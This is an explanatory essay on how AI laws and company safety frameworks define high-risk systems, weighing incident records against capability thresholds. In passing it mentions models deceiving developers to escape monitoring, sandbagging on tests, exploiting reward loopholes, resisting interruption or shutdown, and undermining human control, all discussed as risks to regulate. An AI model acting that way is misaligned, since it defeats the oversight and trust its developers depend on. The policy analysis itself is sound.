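# Defining high-risk AI by past incidents or by anticipated capabilities

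## What separates a backward-looking risk category from a forward-looking one?

Lawmakers, and companies that write safety policies for their own models, usually class some artificial intelligence (AI) systems as "high-risk" and reserve their strictest requirements for them. They choose these systems in different ways. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates is high-risk. Discrimination in hiring was already a known harm long before employers used such software. Several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they treat a model as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One common threshold concerns help with making biological weapons, because the companies fear a biological attack and want to prevent it from happening even once.

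Hiring software is thus the usual example of a backward-looking category, one justified mainly by harms already on record. The weapons threshold defines a forward-looking category, justified mainly by harms that are expected but have not yet occurred, or not at scale. Policymakers now face both kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) as "already causing real-world harm" and warns of further risks that "have not yet materialized", in passages quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, summarising the same review, notes that AI abilities are advancing faster than the evidence about harms, and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

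### Harm, hazard, risk, incident

Engineers define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. IADC Lexicon's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces this definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards. The guide's 1999 edition said "physical injury", but the 2014 edition dropped "physical". AI policy has broadened the definition further. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also counts psychological harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. The broader definition matters here because, under the engineers' definition, an applicant rejected by a biased program may have suffered no harm.

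Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm (*hazard*, 2013). A wet floor is a hazard whether or not anyone slips. Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" for events and circumstances in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but the legislators left open how to combine the two. If they are simply multiplied, a system with a one-in-ten chance of injuring one person per use is as risky as a system with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 100,000, because both average 0.1 injuries per use. Yet a thousand uses of the first system would leave about a hundred injuries on record, while a thousand uses of the second would almost certainly leave none.

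Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that certain AI technologies present "deep uncertainties", in which neither the probability nor the size of a bad outcome can be calculated. This problem is worst for forward-looking categories, which have no past frequency to start from. It is also a reason to base a threshold on what a system can do, which a developer can test, rather than on the probability of harm.

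An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. The 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* opens with an example, a $25.6 million financial scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official usage and the public databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the OECD's definition of an incident requires realised harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm".

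Near misses are hard to classify as backward-looking or forward-looking because they happened but hurt nobody. A category based only on near misses is therefore forward-looking, though it has firmer evidence than one based on hypothetical scenarios. AI policy has few near misses to draw on. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

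### What the label does

A category is a class that rulemakers define in advance, with duties attached to whatever falls inside it. They do this partly because, as Fry explains, regulators often have less time and money than their work requires, so they rank activities by risk, concentrate on the riskiest and leave the rest fairly free.

The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems duties that providers of minimal-risk systems do not have. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these duties, including a risk-management system, quality criteria for data, technical documentation and automatic logging. Before sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements, and the provider must enter it in an EU database. After sale, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities.

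Where the line is drawn therefore matters a good deal, and similar products can fall on different sides of it. Under European Commission guidance, a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, one that only schedules interviews is exempt, and one that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the hiring category.

### The evidence and the thing classified

It is easy to confuse the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking categories with the difference between lists of uses and capability thresholds. EU law somewhat encourages this confusion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the EU AI Act's "high-risk" systems, which qualify by their intended use, with its general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", which qualify by high-impact capabilities. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training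 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A program that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, while the model underneath it may pose a systemic risk before anyone uses it.

But what a category classifies is one choice, and what evidence its makers have for it is another.

Backward-looking and forward-looking risk categories differ first in their evidence. A backward-looking category relies on harm recorded in incident reports. In its plainest form, this means using the reports to identify high-risk systems, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) expect policymakers to do in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. A forward-looking category relies on expected harm, which is estimated from tests of what models can do and from threat models, step-by-step accounts of how an ability would lead to harm. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends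 solutions*, Bengio's review recommends layering all of these sources.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes between classifying AI by technical approach ("how it is made"), application ("what it is used for") and capability ("what it can do"). Each can be paired with backward-looking or forward-looking evidence, and there are examples of all six combinations.

| | Mainly recorded harm | Mainly expected harm |
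|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Software for choosing job applicants | AI in critical infrastructure |
| **Capability** | Systems that can readily produce non-consensual intimate images and lack adequate safeguards | Models that could help someone make a biological weapon |
| **Technique** | Supervised learning, as a source of discrimination | Reinforcement learning, as a source of uncontrolled behaviour |

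Even the hiring entry is partly forward-looking. The Commission says it worries that such systems may perpetuate "historical patterns of discrimination", but the long history behind that worry is largely of what employers did. The EU AI Act's *Recital 57*, which gives the legislators' reasons, treats the software's own effect as a possibility, saying it "may have an appreciable impact" on careers and livelihoods.

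The infrastructure entry relies much more on expected harm. Fry describes it as covering systems that could put citizens' life and health at risk, and lawmakers did not need an AI-caused blackout to list them. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, the EU AI Act's *Article 7* directs it to weigh harm that a system has already caused or significant concerns about the likelihood of harm.

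In the intimate-image example, by contrast, past events led to a test of ability. In July 2026 EU legislators banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems as the reason, and the evidence came from victims. The ban covers products built for this purpose, as well as any other system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards against them. A general image generator is therefore judged by what it can be made to produce. The rule is a prohibition rather than a high-risk tier, and developers may still build the underlying capability.

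Schuett offered both entries in the bottom row as examples of regulatory targets. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, can reproduce the biases in those examples, and people already use it in systems that select employees or advise judges. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards. Schuett worries that such a program may damage its surroundings while pursuing a goal, exploit loopholes in the reward, or be hard to interrupt safely. Researchers had identified these risks mostly through theory and experiment, not from injuries.

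Risk categories defined by technique are brittle, whether they are based on past incidents or anticipated capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues say that a classification by method made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Schuett advises combining elements, as in a rule that covers facial recognition that uses supervised learning and is used by police.

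### Missed harms and false alarms

A risk category can fail by leaving out a system that does serious harm (a missed harm) or by imposing duties on systems that would have done no serious harm (a false alarm). Schuett uses the legal terms under-inclusive and over-inclusive for these faults.

Backward-looking categories tend to miss harms because nobody can add an entry until somebody has been hurt and somebody else has noticed. A novel harm is one that no existing category covered when it first appeared or when someone first predicted it. Backward-looking categories cannot cover such a harm until it has happened at least once. Noticing can also be slow. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and they warn that providers may never detect harms spread thinly over many people.

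Forward-looking categories tend to produce false alarms, because people can describe far more disasters than will happen and have no record of past incidents to help them rule out the implausible ones.

These are only tendencies. A backward-looking category can also raise false alarms if its makers draw it wider than the incidents that prompted it, or keep it after developers have fixed the fault. A forward-looking one can also miss risks that nobody imagined. Errors also depend on whether the category is defined by uses, capabilities or techniques. Schuett judges all three under-inclusive when taken alone, and all but uses over-inclusive as well. His example of an over-inclusive capability is manipulating physical objects, which both industrial robots and vending machines can do. A capability threshold built on scenarios can therefore raise false alarms for two separate reasons, because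 it is forward-looking and because it is defined by capability. This may be why people so easily confuse the two distinctions.

Whether a missed harm is worse than a false alarm depends on the cost of each. Suppose a harm would cost €1 billion, and duties costing €10 million would prevent it entirely. The duties are worth imposing whenever the probability of the harm exceeds 1%, so the policy would break even if 99 of every 100 warnings were false alarms. For a harm of €20 million, the probability would have to exceed 50%. A high rate of false alarms therefore need not mean bad judgement, although money is a crude measure of a violated right. False alarms still impose compliance costs. The legislators who amended the AI Act in 2026 conceded that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, partly because technical standards were late. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component",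 saying the old wording could extend the high-risk class further than the risk justified.

### Scoring the record

Arguments about leanings can go on indefinitely. To compare the two approaches on what they have actually caught, one has to put the same questions to every case:

1. Did anyone name the harm in advance, and if so, who?
2. Did the warning become a binding category?
3. Did serious harm come before or after that category?
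4. How long was the lag, the time between the first serious harm and the first binding category that covers it?

To count as naming a harm, a warning must identify roughly who would do what to whom, and by what means. A general remark that AI could be misused is too vague. A threshold that a company sets for itself is a response to the warning, but it is not a binding category until a law makes it enforceable, because the company can drop it.

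The length of the lag depends on whether one counts to the date a law enters into force or the date its duties apply, so a fair account gives both. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk duties for hiring software were not due until August 2026. Legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the legal-news site Mondaq, so they will bind sellers of the software three years and four months after the law entered into force.

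The harder problem is hindsight bias: people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. Memory is also selective. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings in a decade and ten come true. A historian who starts with those ten disasters and searches the archive will find a warning for each, and may conclude that foresight never fails, even though the other 190 warnings came to nothing. Hindsight also distorts how people read incident records. An early report looks like a clear signal once everyone knows the pattern, but at the time it lay among hundreds of unrelated complaints.

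Part of this problem can be fixed by counting a warning only if it was written down before the harm occurred and was specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. Deciding whether a warning came true still takes judgement, and Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of actual incidents among the field's open problems.

Asking the four questions only about harms that happened can reveal misses and lags, but not false alarms. Finding false alarms requires starting from a list of old warnings and following up each one, including the forgotten ones. Even then, a warning that worked can look the same as one that was wrong, because if safeguards stop an attack, there is no attack to record.

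## How are high-risk categories drawn from past incidents?

Officials who build a high-risk category from past incidents depend on other people's decisions. Someone has to report an event, a database's editors or software have to accept it, and annotators have to label it by type. Officials can then compare it with their existing categories and, if none fits, decide whether the harm is serious enough to justify a new one. A harm can be left out at any of these steps.

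The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the EU's high-risk list, includes a typical example. Algorithms flagged people receiving housing benefits as possible fraudsters, which led to needless investigations and violations of rights. The Commission found these incidents in a database that the OECD fills mostly from media coverage. It classified them under access to essential services, judged that the list probably covered them already, and left that part unchanged.

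### From event to record

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources. The AI Incident Database relies more on volunteers. Anyone may submit a report, and a leaderboard encourages people to submit more. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim call such databases a good first step, but find that companies and governments have not supported them and that entries often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

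Coders can label an incident by its cause or by its harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a cause-based scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Coders record what the system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". A harm-based scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Cause labels help engineers prevent a repeat, while harm labels are more useful for deciding what belongs on a high-risk list. The AI Incident Database hosts both schemes and others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, so counts of incidents by type cover only part of the record.

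Even what counts as one incident is unsettled. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to a thousand people, an editor could record one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this choice among the field's open problems.

### What counts as an incident

Whether an event is recorded depends on the definition used. The table compares two general definitions with two legal ones, all as Sidhu and colleagues report them. SB 53 is a 2025 California law on frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work.

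| Definition | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, involving an AI system | Yes |
| OECD, "incident" | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
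| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or from loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its own developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Only through the deception clause |

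Suppose hospital software wrongly marks a patient as fit to go home, and a nurse catches the mistake. The AI Incident Database can include this as a near harm, but the OECD, EU and California definitions exclude it. If the patient goes home and dies, the OECD and EU definitions cover the event too. California's still does not, because an ordinary medical error involves neither a frontier model out of control nor a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in real use rather than in a test designed to provoke it, and nobody is hurt. If the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, California requires the developer to report it, but it would not be an incident under the OECD definition or a serious incident under the EU's.

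The legal definitions are narrower because they trigger duties. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's legislators first drafted a definition with a much higher threshold, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and then adopted California's definition.

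Policymakers who draw categories from the legal reports alone would therefore see few near misses, although these give the earliest evidence that a harm is possible. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, in line with research on industrial safety. Counting them means that companies have to write more reports and authorities have to read more.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has two high-risk lists. Annex I lists product-safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices. An AI system is generally high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; access to essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the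 administration of justice and democratic processes.

Only specific use cases within these areas count as high-risk. Under biometrics, *Annex III* includes systems that identify people remotely but excludes those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Under essential services, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A system that matches a listed use can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk. The provider must document this judgement before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see it.

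Recorded harm only partly determined which uses were originally listed as high-risk. When the Commission prepared its 2021 proposal, it argued that certain systems are opaque, complex, dependent on data and able to act with some autonomy, and that these features might endanger safety and rights and make existing law hard to enforce. Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, then settled the list in negotiations. They included credit scoring, like hiring software, because of a similar mix of recorded and expected discrimination. The Commission's own tally of incidents begins in January 2024, after those negotiations had ended, so it has served only to check the existing list.

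Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may add a use case if it poses a risk equal to or greater than that of the uses already listed. It must weigh eleven criteria, and none of them looks only to the past. Two mix past and future: how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, and whether it has already caused harm or given rise to significant concerns, as shown for example by documented allegations. Three look ahead, to the potential extent of the harm, how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome, and the likely benefits. The remaining six describe the system and its setting as they stand:

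- its intended purpose
- the data it processes
- its autonomy, and whether a human can override it
- how far people depend on the outcome
- whether those affected are vulnerable or in a weak position
- what protection and redress existing law provides

Article 7 does not require the European Commission to wait for an injury before adding a category. But new entries must be compared with existing ones, so the first list sets the standard for later additions. In its review, the Commission interprets the test as requiring "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and says that novelty or public concern is insufficient. New entries may therefore face a stricter standard of proof than some original entries did, including AI in critical infrastructure.

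On its own, the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, and Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, or six if either extends the period. A ninth area would need new legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028. The Dutch organisation ALLAI criticised the restriction to existing areas in *AIA in-depth #3a*, its analysis of the 2021 proposal, and also objected that the criteria favoured some considerations and excluded others. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

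The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left Article 7 unchanged. The duties for all of Annex III, including hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because of the postponement, officials will have to wait longer for evidence of how the high-risk rules work in practice.

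### The first review, step by step

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to check each year whether the high-risk uses and the list of banned practices need changing. For the first review, published on 20 May 2026, the Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded from January 2024 to May 2025 into six groups, according to which part of the Act, if any, would deal with them.

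| Group | Approximate share | Examined further? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or dealt with by other EU law (such as privacy breaches, copyright disputes and military uses) | Almost half | No |
| AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10% | No |
| Breaches of transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes | Not given | No |
| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm when reported | Not given | No |
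| Possibly banned practices | 20% | Yes |
| Possibly high-risk uses under Annex III | 10% | Yes |

The last two shares follow from the European Commission's statement that it examined around 30% of the incidents closely, two thirds of them in connection with the bans. That leaves roughly 380 incidents to test the high-risk list. The Commission gave few precise proportions because the database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident with confidence.

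The Commission excluded hypothetical risks, which made this part of the review more backward-looking than Article 7 requires. It did keep reports of damage that had been "reasonably likely to occur", but a report that described a credible danger without describing any damage could easily be discarded.

The Commission then compared the remaining incidents with the listed uses. Many matched an existing entry, as the housing-benefit cases did. Others belonged to a listed area but seemed less serious than the uses already there. For example, cameras that detect traffic offences are a form of law enforcement, but the Commission reasoned that they mostly concern administrative offences, which have milder consequences than crimes. A considerable number of incidents belonged to a listed area and were potentially serious but had no clear match. Political disinformation campaigns, largely using deepfake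 videos and images, were the most notable of these. The Commission flagged them for monitoring and said that its forthcoming guidelines would clarify whether some of the systems already counted as tools for influencing elections.

The incidents exposed a gap in the prohibitions concerning AI-generated sexual images made without consent, and legislators closed it with a ban two months later. The Commission also flagged scams and financial fraud. Existing bans on manipulative AI might cover these, but only if the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the AI system.

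Other concerns came from the Commission's consultation in the summer of 2025, which received 547 responses. Around 20% of respondents suggested changes to the high-risk uses or areas, and the Commission flagged several of their topics for monitoring, including tenant screening, debt collection and a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure. It counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, which probably overstates support for keeping it unchanged. Many national governments opposed any change for the time being because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

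The Commission proposed no change to Annex III. That was defensible for a first review of rules not yet in force, but the newest incidents in the sample were almost a year old when the review appeared. Questions about what the existing entries covered had to wait for the guidelines, which were still a draft. The Commission had published that draft one day before the review, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

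Two of the concerns that governments raised test the method especially well, because each involved a system without a clear place on the list.

When one government asked about AI that personalises learning, the European Commission concluded that, for people studying independently, these systems mostly pose less risk than the listed high-risk uses. It cited limited evidence of a high risk of harm and added that it had found no incidents involving them. Counting the absence of incidents against listing is reasonable if harm from such a system would be visible, but poor teaching seldom produces a reportable event. A student who would have learned more with a better tutor will probably never know it, and a journalist is unlikely to write about her. An absence of reports is stronger evidence of safety when many people use a system and are likely to notice its failures.

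The other concern was chatbots that offer mental-health support. Some are already subject to strict rules. A chatbot sold as a treatment may count as a medical device, one that manipulates people harmfully may be banned, and one that recognises emotions may be high-risk as a biometric system. But the Commission found that most of the remaining self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses. Their makers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but little else in the AI Act applies to them specifically. Unlike personalised learning, these chatbots were a recurring worry in the public consultation, but the list has no obvious area to which the Commission could add them. Emotional support is not exactly an essential service like housing or credit, so a general entry might well need new legislation. For now, the Commission has promised to monitor these chatbots closely.

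### The case for starting from recorded harm

The best argument for this method is that an incident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people use AI systems in ways their makers did not anticipate, that attackers find new ways to abuse them, and that unexpected behaviour can emerge after release. Tests before release mostly cover failures that somebody has already imagined. An incident also shows that each step leading to harm actually happened, because someone used the system, the safeguards failed and a person suffered, whereas a threat model has to assume at least some of those steps.

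Recorded harm also gives a rule legitimacy. High-risk duties cost companies money, and companies can examine and dispute the cases behind a listing. Victims can point to what happened to them without having to prove that harm will occur in the future. Legitimacy is especially important when the Commission extends the list itself, because it is then changing the reach of a law without a full legislative process. Requiring demonstrable risk makes it harder for officials to list whatever alarms the public and for companies to dismiss a listing as speculation.

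Finally, incidents can help keep duties in proportion. They show who was hurt and how badly, which helps officials distinguish a serious use from a milder one in the same field. For example, someone who based the categories only on the worst imaginable abuse of a police camera might have put the traffic cameras in the same class as systems that track suspects by their faces.

Evidence from past incidents is a strong reason to list a use as high-risk. The method's main faults appear when a use is left off the list for lack of such evidence, which is a much weaker reason.

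### Where the record is weak

Databases that rely on press reports reflect what journalists choose to cover. A deepfake of a politician is more likely to be reported than a rejected job application because it is public, easy to describe and likely to attract readers. This may partly explain the large number of disinformation incidents in the European Commission's sample. The Commission acknowledges that its sources are neither complete nor fully verified, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe.

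Defenders can reply that this is a fault of today's databases and that better reporting would fix it. Aviation shows that high reporting rates are possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had also filed. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need similarly varied channels, because developers, the businesses that use their models, and the people affected each know different things.

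They also warn against using one system for every purpose. If a regulator collects voluntary reports to learn from mistakes and then fines companies based on those reports, the companies will stop sending them. A regulator that wants both learning and accountability may need separate systems. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

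Better channels would only partly solve the EU's problem, because the duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on providers of systems already classed as high-risk. A use outside the list generates few official reports, and the shortage of reports then counts against listing it. Article 7 partly addresses this by providing that the Commission may also consider allegations sent to national authorities and other documented reports. The Commission has asked those authorities to watch for unlisted uses within the eight areas. But someone still has to notice the harm and complain, and the Commission cannot on its own list a use outside all eight areas, however many complaints it attracts.

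Slow and thinly spread harms are even harder to record. Suppose a hiring program slightly lowers the chances of every applicant over 50. Each rejection looks ordinary, and no applicant can see how the program scored the others. In 2021 the Commission argued that people may not notice when an opaque system violates their rights, and may struggle to prove it if they do. One proposed remedy is to collect all incidents, however minor, so that harms that seem insignificant alone become visible together. This would help when people recognise and report small harms, but the applicants over 50 would not know they had anything to report. Their treatment would come to light only if somebody compared the program's decisions across age groups. Such harms are sometimes recorded, as in the housing-benefit cases, but people may suffer them for a long time first.

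Incident counts also leave out how often people use each system, so on their own they are a poor measure of risk. If a popular assistant causes 100 recorded incidents in 100 million uses, its rate is one in a million. A specialised tool with five incidents in 10,000 uses has a rate of one in 2,000. The tool is 500 times as likely to cause an incident per use, although the assistant has 20 times as many entries in the database.

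Some decisions do not require knowing the rate of harm. A single well-documented death can prove that a harm is possible, and a ban on an abusive practice hardly depends on how often the practice succeeds. But Article 7 calls for a comparison of risks, and the law defines risk partly by probability. The Commission must also consider how widely people use a system, which incident databases do not record. The EU's register of high-risk systems will not supply this figure either, because it lists products but not how often people use them. Companies often have such figures, and the Commission could ask for them before its next review.

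## How are high-risk categories drawn from anticipated capabilities?

Incident records don't cover harms that haven't happened yet, so developers and lawmakers who want a category for such a harm have to start from the outcome they fear and work back to the ability that would make it possible. They write a threat model, identify what an attacker now lacks, describe a threshold, choose tests for it, and attach safeguards to any model that reaches it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities" that a model would need to cause it.

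### From an imagined harm to a threshold

In a threat model for a biological attack, the imagined harm is mass death, and the model has to include someone who might cause it, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree and little money. That person would have to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, and would probably fail at one of these steps for lack of expertise.

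When one step of a task is much harder than the others, the ability to help with that step is the one worth a threshold, because help there raises a novice's chance of success the most. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 1,600. A model that makes one of the easier steps certain only doubles this chance, while a model that raises the chance of completing the hardest step from 1% to 20% multiplies it by 20, to 1 in 80.

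Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because different attackers lack different kinds of expertise. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. This team is well trained, but it would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a novel weapon whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches the second threshold if it can substitute for that specialist. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if only the AI models of 2023 existed.

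The tests follow from the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates is an estimate of what the model contributes. Google also gives a model extra tools and computing power during tests, since attackers might do the same. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones so that a model is less likely to cross a real one between rounds of testing.

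Developers then choose safeguards to suit the attacker. To stop novices, Anthropic uses programs that screen conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report ways round its defences, and protection of the model's weights. Google recommends only moderately strong protection of the weights at its biological threshold because the amateurs who would gain most from the model probably could not steal them. It recommends much stronger protection for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build far more dangerous models.

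### A cyber threshold followed to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each tracked danger. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Critical cyber level is based on the threat of an attacker using a model to break into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own, by methods that defenders have not seen before. Such attacks have traditionally been limited by the shortage of experts who can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore set the threshold at a model that, given suitable tools, can find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step.

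In August 2026 OpenAI warned that a new model, Astra, might reach its Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. The revision followed a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so past incidents may have influenced even this category, which is based on anticipated capabilities. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had placed there. The company decided to strengthen the safeguards and prepare the model for release.

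The forward-looking category partly worked here, since OpenAI classified the model before releasing it. But a forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out after the 2025 revision that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still revising its rules when a model approached the Critical threshold, so it lost some of the time that an early threshold is supposed to provide.

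### How each company chooses its categories

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026, and Google's framework, which Google DeepMind applies, dates from April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework while revising it. The three companies use similar terms, but they agree on less than those terms suggest.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
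| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Threshold, plus a lower "tracked" level | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Same thresholds as chemical and biological | Research Category |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Threshold | Tracked Category |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Two thresholds | Tracked Category |
| Models that undermine human control | Threshold | Lower "tracked" level | Research Categories |
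| Manipulation or persuasion | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Dropped in April 2025 |

OpenAI has the most explicit entrance test. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria, all of which a danger must meet:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that tests can follow the ability as it grows.
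- It is severe. OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It is new, in that nobody could have done the same thing at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

Dangers that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for its main list can become Research Categories, which the company studies without attaching the same duties. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Requiring dangers to be measurable is sensible for a company that has to run the tests, but it can keep a danger off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it.

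Google relies more on general judgement. It surveys a wide range of risks and selects those where early research suggests that severe harm is most likely. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Anthropic's policy has no comparable list of criteria for including a risk. Instead, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and promises to explain in them how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess.

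Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Google requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its main thresholds. This is a written argument that the developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must accept it before general release. Anthropic's first policy went further and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research and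 cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The companies differ most clearly on persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, but dropped it on 15 April 2025. It said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Google added a category for "harmful manipulation" on 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and that Google had developed new tests that included human participants.

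The companies may not disagree much about the facts. Google acknowledges that manipulation tends to do harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself, and cites this as a reason to avoid costly security measures. Because the harm is slow, persuasion is also a poor fit for OpenAI's last criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or irremediable. Whether manipulation counts as a category therefore depends partly on the criteria for including one, and no experiment could settle which criteria are right. Google still calls its threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

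### Systemic and catastrophic risk in law

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But lawmakers drew their categories differently.

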